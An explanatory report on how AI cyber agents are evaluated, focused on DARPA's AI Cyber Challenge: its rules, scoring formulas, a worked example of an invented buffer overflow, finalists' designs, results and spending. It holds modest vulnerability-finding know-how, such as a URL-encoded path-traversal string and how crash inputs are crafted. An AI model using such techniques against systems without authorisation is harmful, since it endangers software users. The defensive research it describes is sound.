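The harness often affects how many tokens an agent uses more than whether it succeeds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and found that success rates differed by at most eight points, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40. A strict token limit would therefore make a model in an inefficient harness look weaker than it is.

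Alias Robotics' own tests show how the budget can change a score. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, alias1 solved 31% of the *Cybench* challenges with one attempt of up to 100 steps, against 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a later test on nearly the same challenges, alias1 had three attempts of up to 300 steps and solved 42%. *Cybersecurity AI* compares models at $10 and $40 per challenge and reports that alias1's score falls less than its competitors' under the smaller budget. A company can thus choose the budget that suits its model, so an independent evaluator should report results at several budgets.

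A crossed design needs many runs because each combination of model and harness must be repeated. *Harness or Model?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their developers' harnesses and in a neutral one. After cutting the number of runs from three to two, the researchers expected to detect only differences of about 12 points or more, which is larger than most of the harness effects above.

Government evaluators have tried part of this approach on hacking tasks. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), British, European and Australian bodies ran two open models on *Cybench* and InterCode-CTF while varying the set-up, for instance by removing the Python tool or adding instructions to reason step by step. The report identifies the models only as Model E and Model F, so its results can't be used to rank developers, but they show how sensitive such scores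 are to the harness.

A fully crossed test takes far more runs than a contest provides. The seven agents in AI vs. Humans made at most one entry each on 20 challenges, for a maximum of 140 results. The main comparison in *When Agents Fail* covers three models, four harnesses and four repetitions on 739 tasks, or 35,472 attempts. Hacking challenges are also in short supply. A contest's organisers write a few dozen, and once players publish their solutions, the challenges are no longer new to later models. An evaluator would need several contests' worth of unpublished challenges and would have to finish all the runs before the solutions appeared online.

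## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: a contest between machines to find and repair flaws

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's research agency for health. Teams built cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find and repair software flaws on their own. Nobody could help a system while it ran, every finalist had the same budget, and the organisers collected records of what each system did. In the CTFs, these conditions varied from team to team.

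DARPA wanted to protect open-source software, the freely shared code on which much of finance, health care and public infrastructure depends. DARPA (2024) announced that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would supply models and expert advice. The prizes totaled $29.5 million, and teams had to agree to release their systems as open source to accept one.

DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. The competing systems found, exploited and patched flaws in simplified compiled programs, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by Team Atlanta, an AIxCC finalist. The programs ran on an operating system made for the contest. The systems had no large language models and relied on techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program many altered inputs until one makes it fail. AIxCC used real projects written in C and Java and did not include exploitation in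 the task.

### How the contest differs from a CTF

| | AI vs. Humans, March 2025 | AIxCC final, from 26 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | About 160 human and AI teams | Seven automatic systems |
| Task | 20 puzzles written for the contest | 48 scored challenges in 24 open-source projects |
| Proof of success | A flag | An input that crashes the program, or a working repair |
| Help during the run | Possible, and the scoreboard did not record it | None |
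| Spending | Up to each team | $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models |
| Speed | Broke ties | Changed the value of every submission by up to half |

In the CTFs, the evidence that an agent worked alone was usually its operator's word. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), however, teams lost access to their own cloud accounts when a round opened. During the round, a system could reach only the competition server, approved commercial models and the files it needed to build the software. The contest therefore also tested reliability. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a repair system for the contest, points out that a failure in one component could stop a whole system.

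The projects included the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count 63 planted flaws. The organisers wrote most of these by hand in imitation of old ones, so that models could not have seen the fixes in training. The study draws on the finalists' code and the official competition database. Its contributors include Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta, which won, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers, so it isn't an outside audit.

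In 16 of the 48 challenges, the system had 12 hours to search a whole project. In the other 32, it had six hours to find flaws that a recent change to the code had introduced or exposed. When the organisers had planted a flaw in such a change, the change was 163 to 1,407 lines long, so there was much less code to search. Eight challenges had no planted flaw, so a system could score on them only by finding a real one. This partly addresses Glazunov and Brand's objection that test puzzles always contain a bug.

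Because the original projects are public, a system could have looked for planted flaws by comparing a challenge with the published code. DARPA allowed this in the semifinal, after altering the projects enough to make the method less useful. In the final, it warned that such comparisons would probably lead to disqualification.

Even with equal budgets, a team's rank still describes its whole entry and not just the models in it, as in a CTF.

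### The semifinal of August 2024

The semifinal took place at the DEF CON conference. Every system received the same five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, the automation server Jenkins, and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents.

DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) required a system to submit an input that triggered a flaw, and to name the commit, or recorded change, that had introduced it and the sanitizer that would detect it. The organisers had added the flaws to each project as a series of commits, with at most one flaw in each. A sanitizer is a tool that watches a running program and reports unsafe behaviour, such as writing outside the memory set aside for it. After submitting a flaw, the system could submit a patch, but only for a flaw it had found itself.

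Together, the systems found 22 different planted flaws and patched 15 of them, 11 in C and four in Java, according to DARPA (2024). They found flaws in all five projects and repaired flaws in four. Any single system may have found far fewer. Team Atlanta's system also found a real bug in SQLite3, which DARPA reported to the project.

The seven finalists were 42-b3yond-6ug, all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, Lacrosse, Shellphish, Team Atlanta, Theori and Trail of Bits. Each won $2 million. According to the AIxCC organisers' dashboard, every finalist had found more than one flaw in more than one class, but a system could have met that standard by finding only two of the 22 flaws.

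Repairs counted for more than discoveries. In simplified form, the score was:

`score = diversity × accuracy × (α × log10(1 + discoveries / α) + β × patches)`

The diversity multiplier rose from 1 towards 2 as a system found and patched more classes of flaw, and the organisers set the constants α and β. Because of the logarithm, each further discovery added fewer points than the one before. If α were 10, ten discoveries would earn 3.0 points and twenty would earn 4.8, while every patch would add the same β. Trail of Bits, a security company, estimated that a patch was worth roughly three times as much as a discovery.

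Published counts of the entrants disagree. Trail of Bits gives 39 teams, and Zhang and colleagues give 42. DARPA received "nearly 40" systems, and ACTION's *AIxCC Finalists* refers to nearly 40 teams with submissions. The most likely explanation is that 42 teams entered and 39 submitted a system. Another figure, about 90, presumably counts every team that registered, but DARPA's announcement of the results doesn't include it. The seven finalists are the top 18% of 39 teams, 17% of 42 or 8% of 90, so the largest count makes the final look most selective, as in AI vs. Humans.

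Zhang and colleagues write that the semifinal revealed a problem with its design. A system that was good at repair but weak at discovery had little to repair, because it could only patch flaws it had found. In the final, a system could submit a patch for any flaw, even one it had not demonstrated. Still, Andrew Carney, who managed the programme for DARPA, later saw evidence that the process of finding a flaw can help a system repair it.

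### One flaw from discovery to repair

An invented flaw shows how the finalists' systems worked. A C library for handling photos reads the caption stored in each image file. The file also contains a number giving the caption's length, and the library copies that many bytes into a 64-byte space in memory without checking that they fit. If the number is 5,000, the library overwrites neighbouring memory.

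The challenge consists of source code and one or more fuzz targets, which are short programs that pass any data they receive to one part of the library. Security engineers also call these programs harnesses, but they are unrelated to the harness around a language model. In the final, a flaw counted only if some input to a fuzz target could make the program crash.

All seven systems ran several fuzzers at once. A fuzzer takes sample files, changes them at random, runs the fuzz target on each version and keeps the versions that reach new code. Five teams brought sample files from public sources. Random changes rarely satisfy an exact requirement, such as a checksum that must match the rest of the file, so fuzzers tend to get stuck there. Six teams therefore had language models read the code and create suitable files, usually by writing a short Python script that produced them.

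Five of the systems also looked for suspicious code directly. Models, often helped by conventional code scanners, picked out candidates, such as a copy operation whose length comes from the file. The system then ranked or filtered them. In four of these systems, an agent then tried to write an input that would trigger each candidate. Some agents worked in two stages. In the example, the first stage would produce a valid photo with a short caption, which reaches the faulty line, and the second would change the stated length to 5,000. The systems passed failed attempts to their fuzzers, because a few random changes might make them work.

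The photo with the false length is a proof of vulnerability, or PoV. The system submits it, and the organisers' server tests it to confirm that the crash is repeatable. The system may find many other files that trigger the same flaw, but duplicates earn nothing extra, so it groups them, for instance by where in the program the crash occurred.

The system then asks a model for a patch, rebuilds the library, and runs the PoV again, usually along with the project's own tests. It returns any failure to the model, which tries again. Four systems first worked out the cause of the crash in a separate step. For example, the model might add a line that rejects captions longer than 64 bytes, after which the library builds, the PoV no longer crashes it, and the tests pass.

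After the deadline, DARPA tests the patch against every PoV that any team submitted for this flaw, along with the organisers' own. Suppose a rival submitted a photo with a stated length of −1. The photo passes the new check because −1 is less than 64. But the copying function reads −1 as a very large positive number, so the library crashes again and the patch scores nothing. A correct patch would also reject negative lengths.

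This rule favoured patches that removed the cause of a flaw over patches that blocked one particular input (Trail of Bits, *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup*, 2025). It also let teams affect each other's scores, which cannot happen in a Jeopardy contest with fixed values. A PoV could defeat a competitor's patch and lower that competitor's accuracy (Trail of Bits, *AIxCC finals*, 2025).

However, the rule tests some patches more thoroughly than others. In an example in DARPA's guide, one flaw has five PoVs, from three teams and the organisers, and another has a single PoV from the only team that found it. A weak patch is much more likely to pass in the second case. The test is weakest for a real flaw that only one system found, because the patch may be tested only against that system's own PoV.

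Finally, the system links its PoV and patch in a bundle, so that the library's maintainers would know which flaw the patch fixes. A bundle may also include one of the reports that the organisers sent to all the systems. Each report described a possible flaw, in the format that automatic code scanners produce. Five of the 13 reports in the final were false alarms, and the systems earned points for correctly judging whether a report was true.

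### Atlantis and Buttercup

Team Atlanta's Atlantis and Trail of Bits' Buttercup, which finished first and second, divided this work very differently. Team Atlanta built Atlantis on the principle that any technique is worth including if it finds something the others miss. It had several independent bug-finding modules that exchanged inputs, along with its own fuzzers and tools that calculate which input would take a program down a particular path. For repairs, it had eight agents of different designs, including off-the-shelf coding agents, and accepted the first valid patch that any of them produced. To Trail of Bits' knowledge, Team Atlanta was the only finalist to fine-tune its own model, a version of Meta's Llama 7B specialised in analysing C code.

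Trail of Bits divided Buttercup's task into a fixed sequence of small jobs and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. Buttercup ran the standard fuzzers and made no separate list of candidate flaws. Its patching agents each had one job, such as finding the cause, fetching the relevant code, writing the change or studying why a previous attempt had failed. The company avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-priced ones would be enough if the problem was well divided.

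Both systems ran without human help but relied on people's knowledge of where and how to look for flaws. Buttercup encodes this knowledge in its sequence of jobs, and Atlantis in its choice of tools. The contest therefore measures how well experts can automate their own work with a language model, and only indirectly how much a model could do without them.

### How the final scored a submission

| Submission | Value if immediate | Value at the deadline |
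|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability (PoV) | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 |
| Correct assessment of a report | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bundle of a PoV and a patch | 4 | 2 |
| Adding the matching report to that bundle | 3 | 3 |

The value of a PoV, patch or assessment falls steadily with time:

`value = weight × (0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time))`

Time for an assessment is counted from when the organisers send out the report. A bundle of a PoV and a patch is worth half their combined value, so its value falls as theirs does. A patch submitted in the last minute still earns more than a PoV submitted immediately.

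A wrong link makes a bundle's value negative. Zhang and colleagues give the range of values as −7 to +7 points, but under DARPA's guide, a bundle with a wrong link earns no points for the report, so the loss should be at most 4 points.

The accuracy multiplier then applies to the total for the challenge, where r is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate:

`multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4`

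In the photo library example, suppose the challenge lasts 12 hours and the system submits its PoV after 2 hours and a correct patch after 3. It links the two correctly, and 80% of its submissions in the challenge are accurate.

1. The PoV has 10 hours remaining, so it earns 2 × (0.5 + 10/24) = 1.83 points.
2. The patch has 9 hours remaining, so it earns 6 × (0.5 + 9/24) = 5.25 points.
3. The bundle earns half of their sum, which is 3.54 points.
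4. The total is 10.63 points, and the multiplier is 1 − 0.2^4 = 0.9984, which leaves about 10.6.

With the faulty patch that accepts a length of −1, the system would earn nothing for the repair. Read literally, the guide would still count the bundle as correct, because the patch does stop the crash it is paired with, but the bundle's value would fall to 0.92 points. The system would earn about 2.75 points for the flaw before the multiplier. If it had instead written a good patch but bundled the PoV with a patch for a different flaw of the same value, the bundle would subtract 3.54 points instead of adding 3.54. That difference of 7.1 points is more than the patch itself was worth.

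The accuracy multiplier is far more lenient. A system with 50% accuracy loses only 6% of its points and one with 40% loses 13%, although at 20% it loses 41%. If a system has eight accurate submissions, two inaccurate ones and 30 points in a challenge, it loses about 0.12 points for another wrong patch. A correct patch earns at least three, so a guess is worthwhile if it succeeds more than about once in 25 tries. Guessing at that rate would probably not be worthwhile for a maintainer who had to read the other 24 patches.

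Three finalists submitted patches for flaws that they could not demonstrate. They limited the number of these patches and delayed sending them. Theori waited at least 45 minutes, and Lacrosse waited until half an hour before the deadline. Waiting made sense because a system might find a proof of vulnerability (PoV) in the meantime, and if it sent two patches for one flaw, one would count as inaccurate.

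### What the rules measure

In an offensive contest, a team needs to find only one way in and usually loses only time on failed attempts. AIxCC also gave points for keeping software working after a repair, recognising false alarms and linking findings correctly. Every flaw had the same basic value no matter how few systems found it, whereas in some CTFs a challenge is worth less as more teams solve it. A system could therefore do well by handling ordinary flaws quickly and reliably.

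To keep the repair score accurate, DARPA banned fixes that only hide a problem. It gives the example of a program that crashes because it releases the same piece of memory twice. Removing every instruction that releases memory would stop the crash, but the program would use more and more memory as it ran. Automatic tests may miss such a fix, and *PatchIsland* notes that the organisers also checked patches by hand after the competition.

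For anyone interested in offensive ability, AIxCC's largest omission is exploitation. The 5,000-byte caption only has to crash the library. To take control of a computer, an attacker would have to choose bytes that made the program run the attacker's instructions, get past protections such as randomised memory addresses, and make the attack work in a real application as well as in a fuzz target. None of this earned points in AIxCC, although the Cyber Grand Challenge had included exploitation, and pwn challenges in CTFs still require it. A high AIxCC score is therefore evidence that a system can find a weakness, but little evidence that it could exploit one.

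The rules also left out flaws that never cause a crash, such as one that lets a customer see another's invoices on a website. Sanitizers for Java catch some flaws beyond memory errors, including inputs that make a program run an attacker's commands. But a system could score only where the organisers had supplied a fuzz target that reached the faulty code. Five additional challenges in the final had no fuzz targets and did not count towards the score.

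The scoring only partly reflected the quality of a patch. DARPA had planned to grade code style in the semifinal but dropped the idea. In the final, it considered separate recognition for patches that did not slow the software. Neither scoring formula included a penalty for patches that introduced new flaws, though reviewers could still have noticed them.

No human team attempted the same challenges under the same rules, so the scores can't be converted into a percentile among people. They also can't be converted into a time horizon, because that requires human solve times.

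## What decided the AI Cyber Challenge final

DARPA announced the results at DEF CON on 8 August 2025. The seven systems had run for about 143 hours. The organisers released the 48 scored challenges in seven phases. According to *ATLANTIS*, the finalists had already rehearsed in three unscored rounds.

Some of the builders were also leading CTF players. According to DARPA (2025), Theori had won the DEF CON final eight times, and Shellphish formed in 2005 to play in that contest.

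### Scores and prizes

The table gives the scores that Zhang and colleagues took from the official database, with accuracy penalties already deducted.

| Team | PoVs | Patches | Report assessments | Bundles | Final score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | $3 million |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | $1.5 million |
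| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | – |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | – |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | – |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | – |

Team Atlanta beat Trail of Bits by 173.4 points. Patches account for 70 of those points, bundles for 71 and finding flaws for 27. A bundle's value rises with that of its patch, so a system that repaired many flaws earned points for them both as patches and in bundles.

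Points for proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) are the part of the score closest to offensive ability, and ranking the teams by those points alone changes the order. 42-b3yond-6ug, which finished sixth, would have come second, and the next four teams would have been within seven points of each other.

### Three counts of the same flaws

Carney reported in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* repeated the resulting percentages, 77% and 61%. The organisers later recounted the planted flaws and corrected the total to 63, as reported in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

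| | Announced at DEF CON | DARPA's correction | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 70 | 63 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) | Not stated |
| Patched by at least one system | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) | Not stated |
| Real flaws found | 18 | 18 | 25 |
| Real flaws patched | 11 | 11 | 12 |

The first two columns show the same results for the systems with different denominators. The corrected article also states that teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but the 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 that the systems found.

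DARPA compares these rates with those of the semifinal, where the systems found 37% of 59 planted flaws and patched 25%, and concludes that the technology had advanced significantly. It probably had, after a year of work and several new generations of models, but the semifinal used different flaws and a more restricted environment. Running the 2025 systems on the 2024 flaws would show how much of the rise came from better systems, but nobody has published such a test.

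After the announcement, the count of real flaws rose from 18 to 25 and then to 27. Woeste gives the last figure in *Hack to the Future*, where she reports that engineers reproduced all 27 candidates. She works for OSTIF, a non-profit that arranged for the security firm Ada Logics to check the findings and report them to the projects. None of the sources explains the increases, but the later figures may include findings that the organisers had not finished reviewing in August 2025.

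CyberScoop calls these flaws "zero-days", meaning flaws unknown to a program's developers, which makes some of them sound more dangerous than they were. Many of the Java findings listed by Zhang and colleagues are cases of a program running out of memory. Woeste reports that some findings fell outside what the projects treat as security problems. For example, the documentation for Apache POI, a library for Office files, says users should expect any kind of exception when it processes a document, so causing one doesn't count as a security problem. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, had already found another of the flaws. The 18 included one that the maintainers had found and patched in parallel. The systems patched none of the six flaws in C.

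### Systems that stopped working

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the score differences to stability. Trail of Bits stopped gaining points after the third phase and Theori after the fourth, while Team Atlanta scored in all seven.

Wireshark probably triggered both failures. It has 47 fuzz targets, and each takes up 20.9 gigabytes once compiled, so a system that built them all needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because the teams uploaded only part of their logs.

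Lacrosse's failure is better documented. The machine that scheduled its work ran out of memory, and the system's only output was more than 1,200 PoVs for the same planted flaw. The rules treated duplicates as neutral, so Lacrosse's PoV accuracy was perfect. Lacrosse finished last, and at the award ceremony Carney gave it a special mention for a PoV success rate above 95%.

Other systems kept running but lost points because of faults. 42-b3yond-6ug had 41 accurate PoVs, two fewer than Team Atlanta, but a bug in its patch submission left it with three accurate patches. Trail of Bits had 19 accurate patches for 28 accurate PoVs. At that rate, 42-b3yond-6ug would have had about 28 patches and 239 points, enough for second place even without more bundles. This estimate is rough because its system skipped the projects' own tests, so more of its patches might have been faulty.

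Even the winner had a failure. Its system silently did nothing on the Apache POI challenges, which contained seven of the 63 planted flaws.

According to its own account, Team Atlanta caught a bug in its system hours before the deadline. The team had told the system to ignore any file with "fuzz" in its path, to stop it from "repairing" the fuzz targets. A final test showed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" at the start of the project names, so the system would have ignored every file. Patches and bundles earned 78% of Team Atlanta's points. The team later worked out that none of the projects in the scored round had such a name, so the bug would have done no harm.

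The breakdowns can't explain all of Team Atlanta's lead, however. According to the tables in Zhang and colleagues' appendix, only nine of the 63 planted flaws appeared after the third phase. A system that immediately found, patched and bundled all nine, and judged every report correctly, would have earned about 123 points. Those points would have brought Trail of Bits to 342, still 50 behind Team Atlanta. Trail of Bits may also have lost points during the third phase, when Wireshark first appeared. One passage in the paper places nine more flaws in the later phases, which would raise the 123-point maximum, but three of the paper's tables contradict it.

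### Theori's penalty

The component scores on Carney's slides add up to 227.0 points for Theori and 220.0 for Trail of Bits before the accuracy penalty. Theori then lost 16.3 points to the penalty and Trail of Bits lost 0.6, which gave Trail of Bits second place and $1.5 million more in prize money than Theori.

Theori lost 7.2% under the accuracy formula. Team Atlanta's account puts the loss at almost 10% because it applies the formula to Theori's overall accuracy rate of 44%, but the rules calculate accuracy separately for each challenge. The same rule hurt all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, which lost 8.1% despite a higher overall rate of 54%. Its errors must have been concentrated in challenges where it also earned points.

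There are two explanations for Theori's low accuracy. Team Atlanta links it to Theori's choice to submit patches for flaws it had not demonstrated. That strategy produced three correct patches, which would have earned up to 18 points, about as many as Theori lost to the penalty. Zhang and colleagues found that the rejected patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, and suspect that Theori's system produced many patches at once without removing duplicates. Their explanation has better support because they had the official database.

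Only 20 of Theori's 63 counted patches were accurate, but the other 43 were not necessarily bad repairs. For each challenge, the organisers chose the smallest set of patches that fixed all the flaws and counted any other working patch as inaccurate. The accuracy figure therefore measures both how well a system could write repairs and how well it filtered its output.

### What standard tools could do

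A system that failed on a flaw may have lacked the ability, crashed, or never reached it. The logs don't show which of these happened, so Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary tools on every planted flaw under good conditions.

The test for finding flaws ran several copies of a conventional fuzzer in parallel, with no language model. Each fuzz target that contained a planted flaw got 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and the test was repeated three times. In the repair test, two agents received the organisers' proof of vulnerability and crash report for each flaw. One was a minimal agent that searches the code and writes a patch, and the other was Claude Code. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was available during the contest and whose training data ended before the organisers wrote the challenges. Each agent had three runs per flaw, with up to three patches per run, and two experts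 checked the results.

| Tool | Task | Succeeded on |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel fuzzing | Finding | 34 of 63 (30 of 40 in C, 4 of 23 in Java) |
| Minimal agent | Patching | 31 of 63 |
| Claude Code | Patching | 33 of 63 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied these techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. The scores make this plausible, though by a narrow margin. At the average value of Team Atlanta's submissions, 34 PoVs would earn about 63 points, and each correct patch with its bundle would add about nine. The system would need 16 patches to overtake Theori. The agents patched about half of all the flaws, and at that rate the system would patch about 17 of the 34.

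The test conditions were also much easier than those in the contest. The final had 301 fuzz targets, but the test fuzzer ran only on those known to contain a planted flaw. The patching agents received a proof of vulnerability (PoV) for every flaw, including those the fuzzer could not find, and the totals combine the successes of three runs. Competing systems had to do everything at once, on dozens of challenges, in a single attempt, which most finalists found difficult.

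The experts also rejected many of the agents' patches that had passed every automatic check. Claude Code wrote such patches for 53 flaws, and the experts rejected 20 of them (38%). They rejected 26 of the minimal agent's 57 (46%). Some patches stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions without fixing its cause. One for an image library removed the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Relying on automatic checks alone would have overestimated the number of acceptable patches by more than half for both agents.

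Zhang and colleagues compare these failure rates with 16% for Team Atlanta and 21% for Trail of Bits. The comparison probably favours the agents, since the finalists' rates count surplus working patches as failures. But the finalists only had to patch flaws they had found, which may have been the easier ones.

### The 22 flaws that fuzzing missed

The finalists found 22 flaws that the test fuzzer missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 of them. These flaws are the best evidence from the final that the systems could do more than standard tools.

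Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that pointed the system to a recent change in the code. A language model can read the change, guess the flaw and write an input to trigger it. In some cases the program reached the faulty code only through a function pointer, a variable that holds the location of the code to run next, so a search for the function's name would not have led there.

Other flaws could be triggered only by an input in a complicated format, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF file with an embedded form. Systems could work out the format from the source code and then write a valid file.

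The rest involved a condition that gives a fuzzer no sign that it is close to meeting it. In one flaw in Apache Commons Compress, a library for archive files, the correct repair was to decode a file name before cleaning it, so the library evidently cleaned it first. An attacker could write `../`, which moves up one folder, as `%2e%2e%2f`. That string would pass the cleaning step and then be decoded to `../`, so the library could write a file outside the intended folder. A fuzzer has almost no chance of producing that string at random. If it gets half of the string right, the program still runs the same code, so the fuzzer discards the attempt. A model that has read the code can write the string immediately.

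Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of this advantage. Three of the systems consisted mainly of basic fuzzing plus language models, and all three found several of the 22. Only two systems had classic directed fuzzing, which steers a fuzzer towards chosen code without a model. It gave them no unique finds in the recent-change challenges. The argument is reasonable, but nobody tested it by running a finalist's system with its language models switched off.

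The fuzzer and the finalists together found 56 of the 63 flaws. Two of the seven they missed required the system to reproduce several cryptographic steps, such as AES encryption followed by a text encoding. Models made small errors at each step, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for checking the steps would help. CTF agents routinely run a script for this kind of calculation. The other five were in the PDF library PDFBox, where an endless loop repeatedly stopped the fuzzer before it could reach the flaws behind it.

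The finalists found 54 flaws in total, which also implies that all seven systems missed two that plain fuzzing could find. Individual systems missed many more, often for mundane reasons. One flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once discarded valid PoVs. Shadowsocks, a tool for evading internet censorship, had five overflows on different lines of one function, and several systems treated them as a single flaw.

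### Spending and models by developer

Every finalist used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and four also used Google's. The table combines Zhang and colleagues' spending figures, in thousands of dollars, with the three most-used models that Carney listed for each team.

| Team | Computing | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Most-used models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 73.9 | 6.6 | 20.0 | 2.8 | o4-mini, GPT-4o, o3 |
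| Trail of Bits | 18.5 | 0.6 | 20.6 | – | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 |
| Theori | 20.3 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 0.2 | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 63.2 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 1.6 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 |
| Shellphish | 54.9 | 0.4 | 2.6 | – | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 38.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | – | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
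| Lacrosse | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Under 0.1 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini |

Anthropic received about 69% of the money spent on models and OpenAI about 25%. This doesn't show that Claude was better at the task, because teams chose models before the round for many reasons, including price. Which developer's models a system mainly used can also depend on the measure. Team Atlanta's three most-used models were all from OpenAI, but two thirds of its model spending went to Anthropic, probably because the Claude models cost more per request.

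Trail of Bits spent 98% of its model budget on Claude, and Theori spent 71% of its budget on OpenAI's models. They finished nine points apart after penalties reversed their order, and both systems broke down partway through. These results don't show which developer's models were better because, as in the CTFs, each model ran inside a different system, and the effects of the two can't be separated.

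Teams changed models during the two years. Slides hosted by o2lab from all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain's DEF CON talk list a succession of models from GPT-3.5 to o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Team Atlanta reports that small models such as GPT-4o mini often did better than larger ones on its specialised tasks, but it gives no figures.

Trail of Bits (2025) observes that the top two teams spent the most on models and calls it money well spent. Spending on models follows the final ranking closely, with only the third and fourth teams swapped. But a crashed system stops both spending and scoring, so the crashes alone would produce some of this pattern. 42-b3yond-6ug spent only $1,100 on models and came second on PoV points, relying mainly on conventional fuzzing supported by models. Money was not the main constraint, since no team used up its $85,000 for computing or its $50,000 for models.

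DARPA compares the average cost per competition task, about $152, with bug bounties that range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides define a task as a successful PoV, patch, report assessment or bundle, so one flaw could count as several tasks. The $152 figure is also hard to reproduce, because the teams spent $359,000 in total and Zhang and colleagues' accuracy table implies about 430 accurate submissions, or more than $800 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates or only part of the spending.

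### The study's authors and the systems' later use

Several finalists, including Team Atlanta, have ties to Zhang and colleagues' study. The study's contributors include researchers from Texas A&M, whose academics led all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, and from SIFT, the company behind Lacrosse. The study's test fuzzer and minimal patching agent came from Team Atlanta's software. All seven finalists reviewed the parts of the manuscript that concerned them.

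These ties may have softened the paper's judgements of individual systems, but its main findings are not favorable to the finalists. The paper reports Team Atlanta's failure on Apache POI and argues that a reliable system built from standard parts would have beaten most of the field. An independent group could check the baseline results once DARPA has released all the data.

Some of the published systems are easier to run than others. Team Atlanta's competition version needed a large cloud installation, though the team planned a version for a single workstation. Trail of Bits describes Buttercup as ready to run on a laptop. Team Atlanta gave half of its $4 million prize to a Georgia Tech laboratory to continue the research. DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million, or $200,000 per team, for integrating the systems into critical software.

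Woeste reports that the Open Source Security Foundation now hosts two projects from the contest, FuzzingBrain and OSS-CRS. FuzzingBrain has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. Team Atlanta has found 25 flaws in 16 projects with OSS-CRS, a framework that came out of its work, and nine of those flaws have fixes. 42-b3yond-6ug reports 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related components and ten in other programs. These counts can't be used to rank the systems, because the teams chose their own targets and spent unknown amounts. They are still better evidence of practical use than the contest scores, since maintainers had no reason to accept a report just because it would have earned points.
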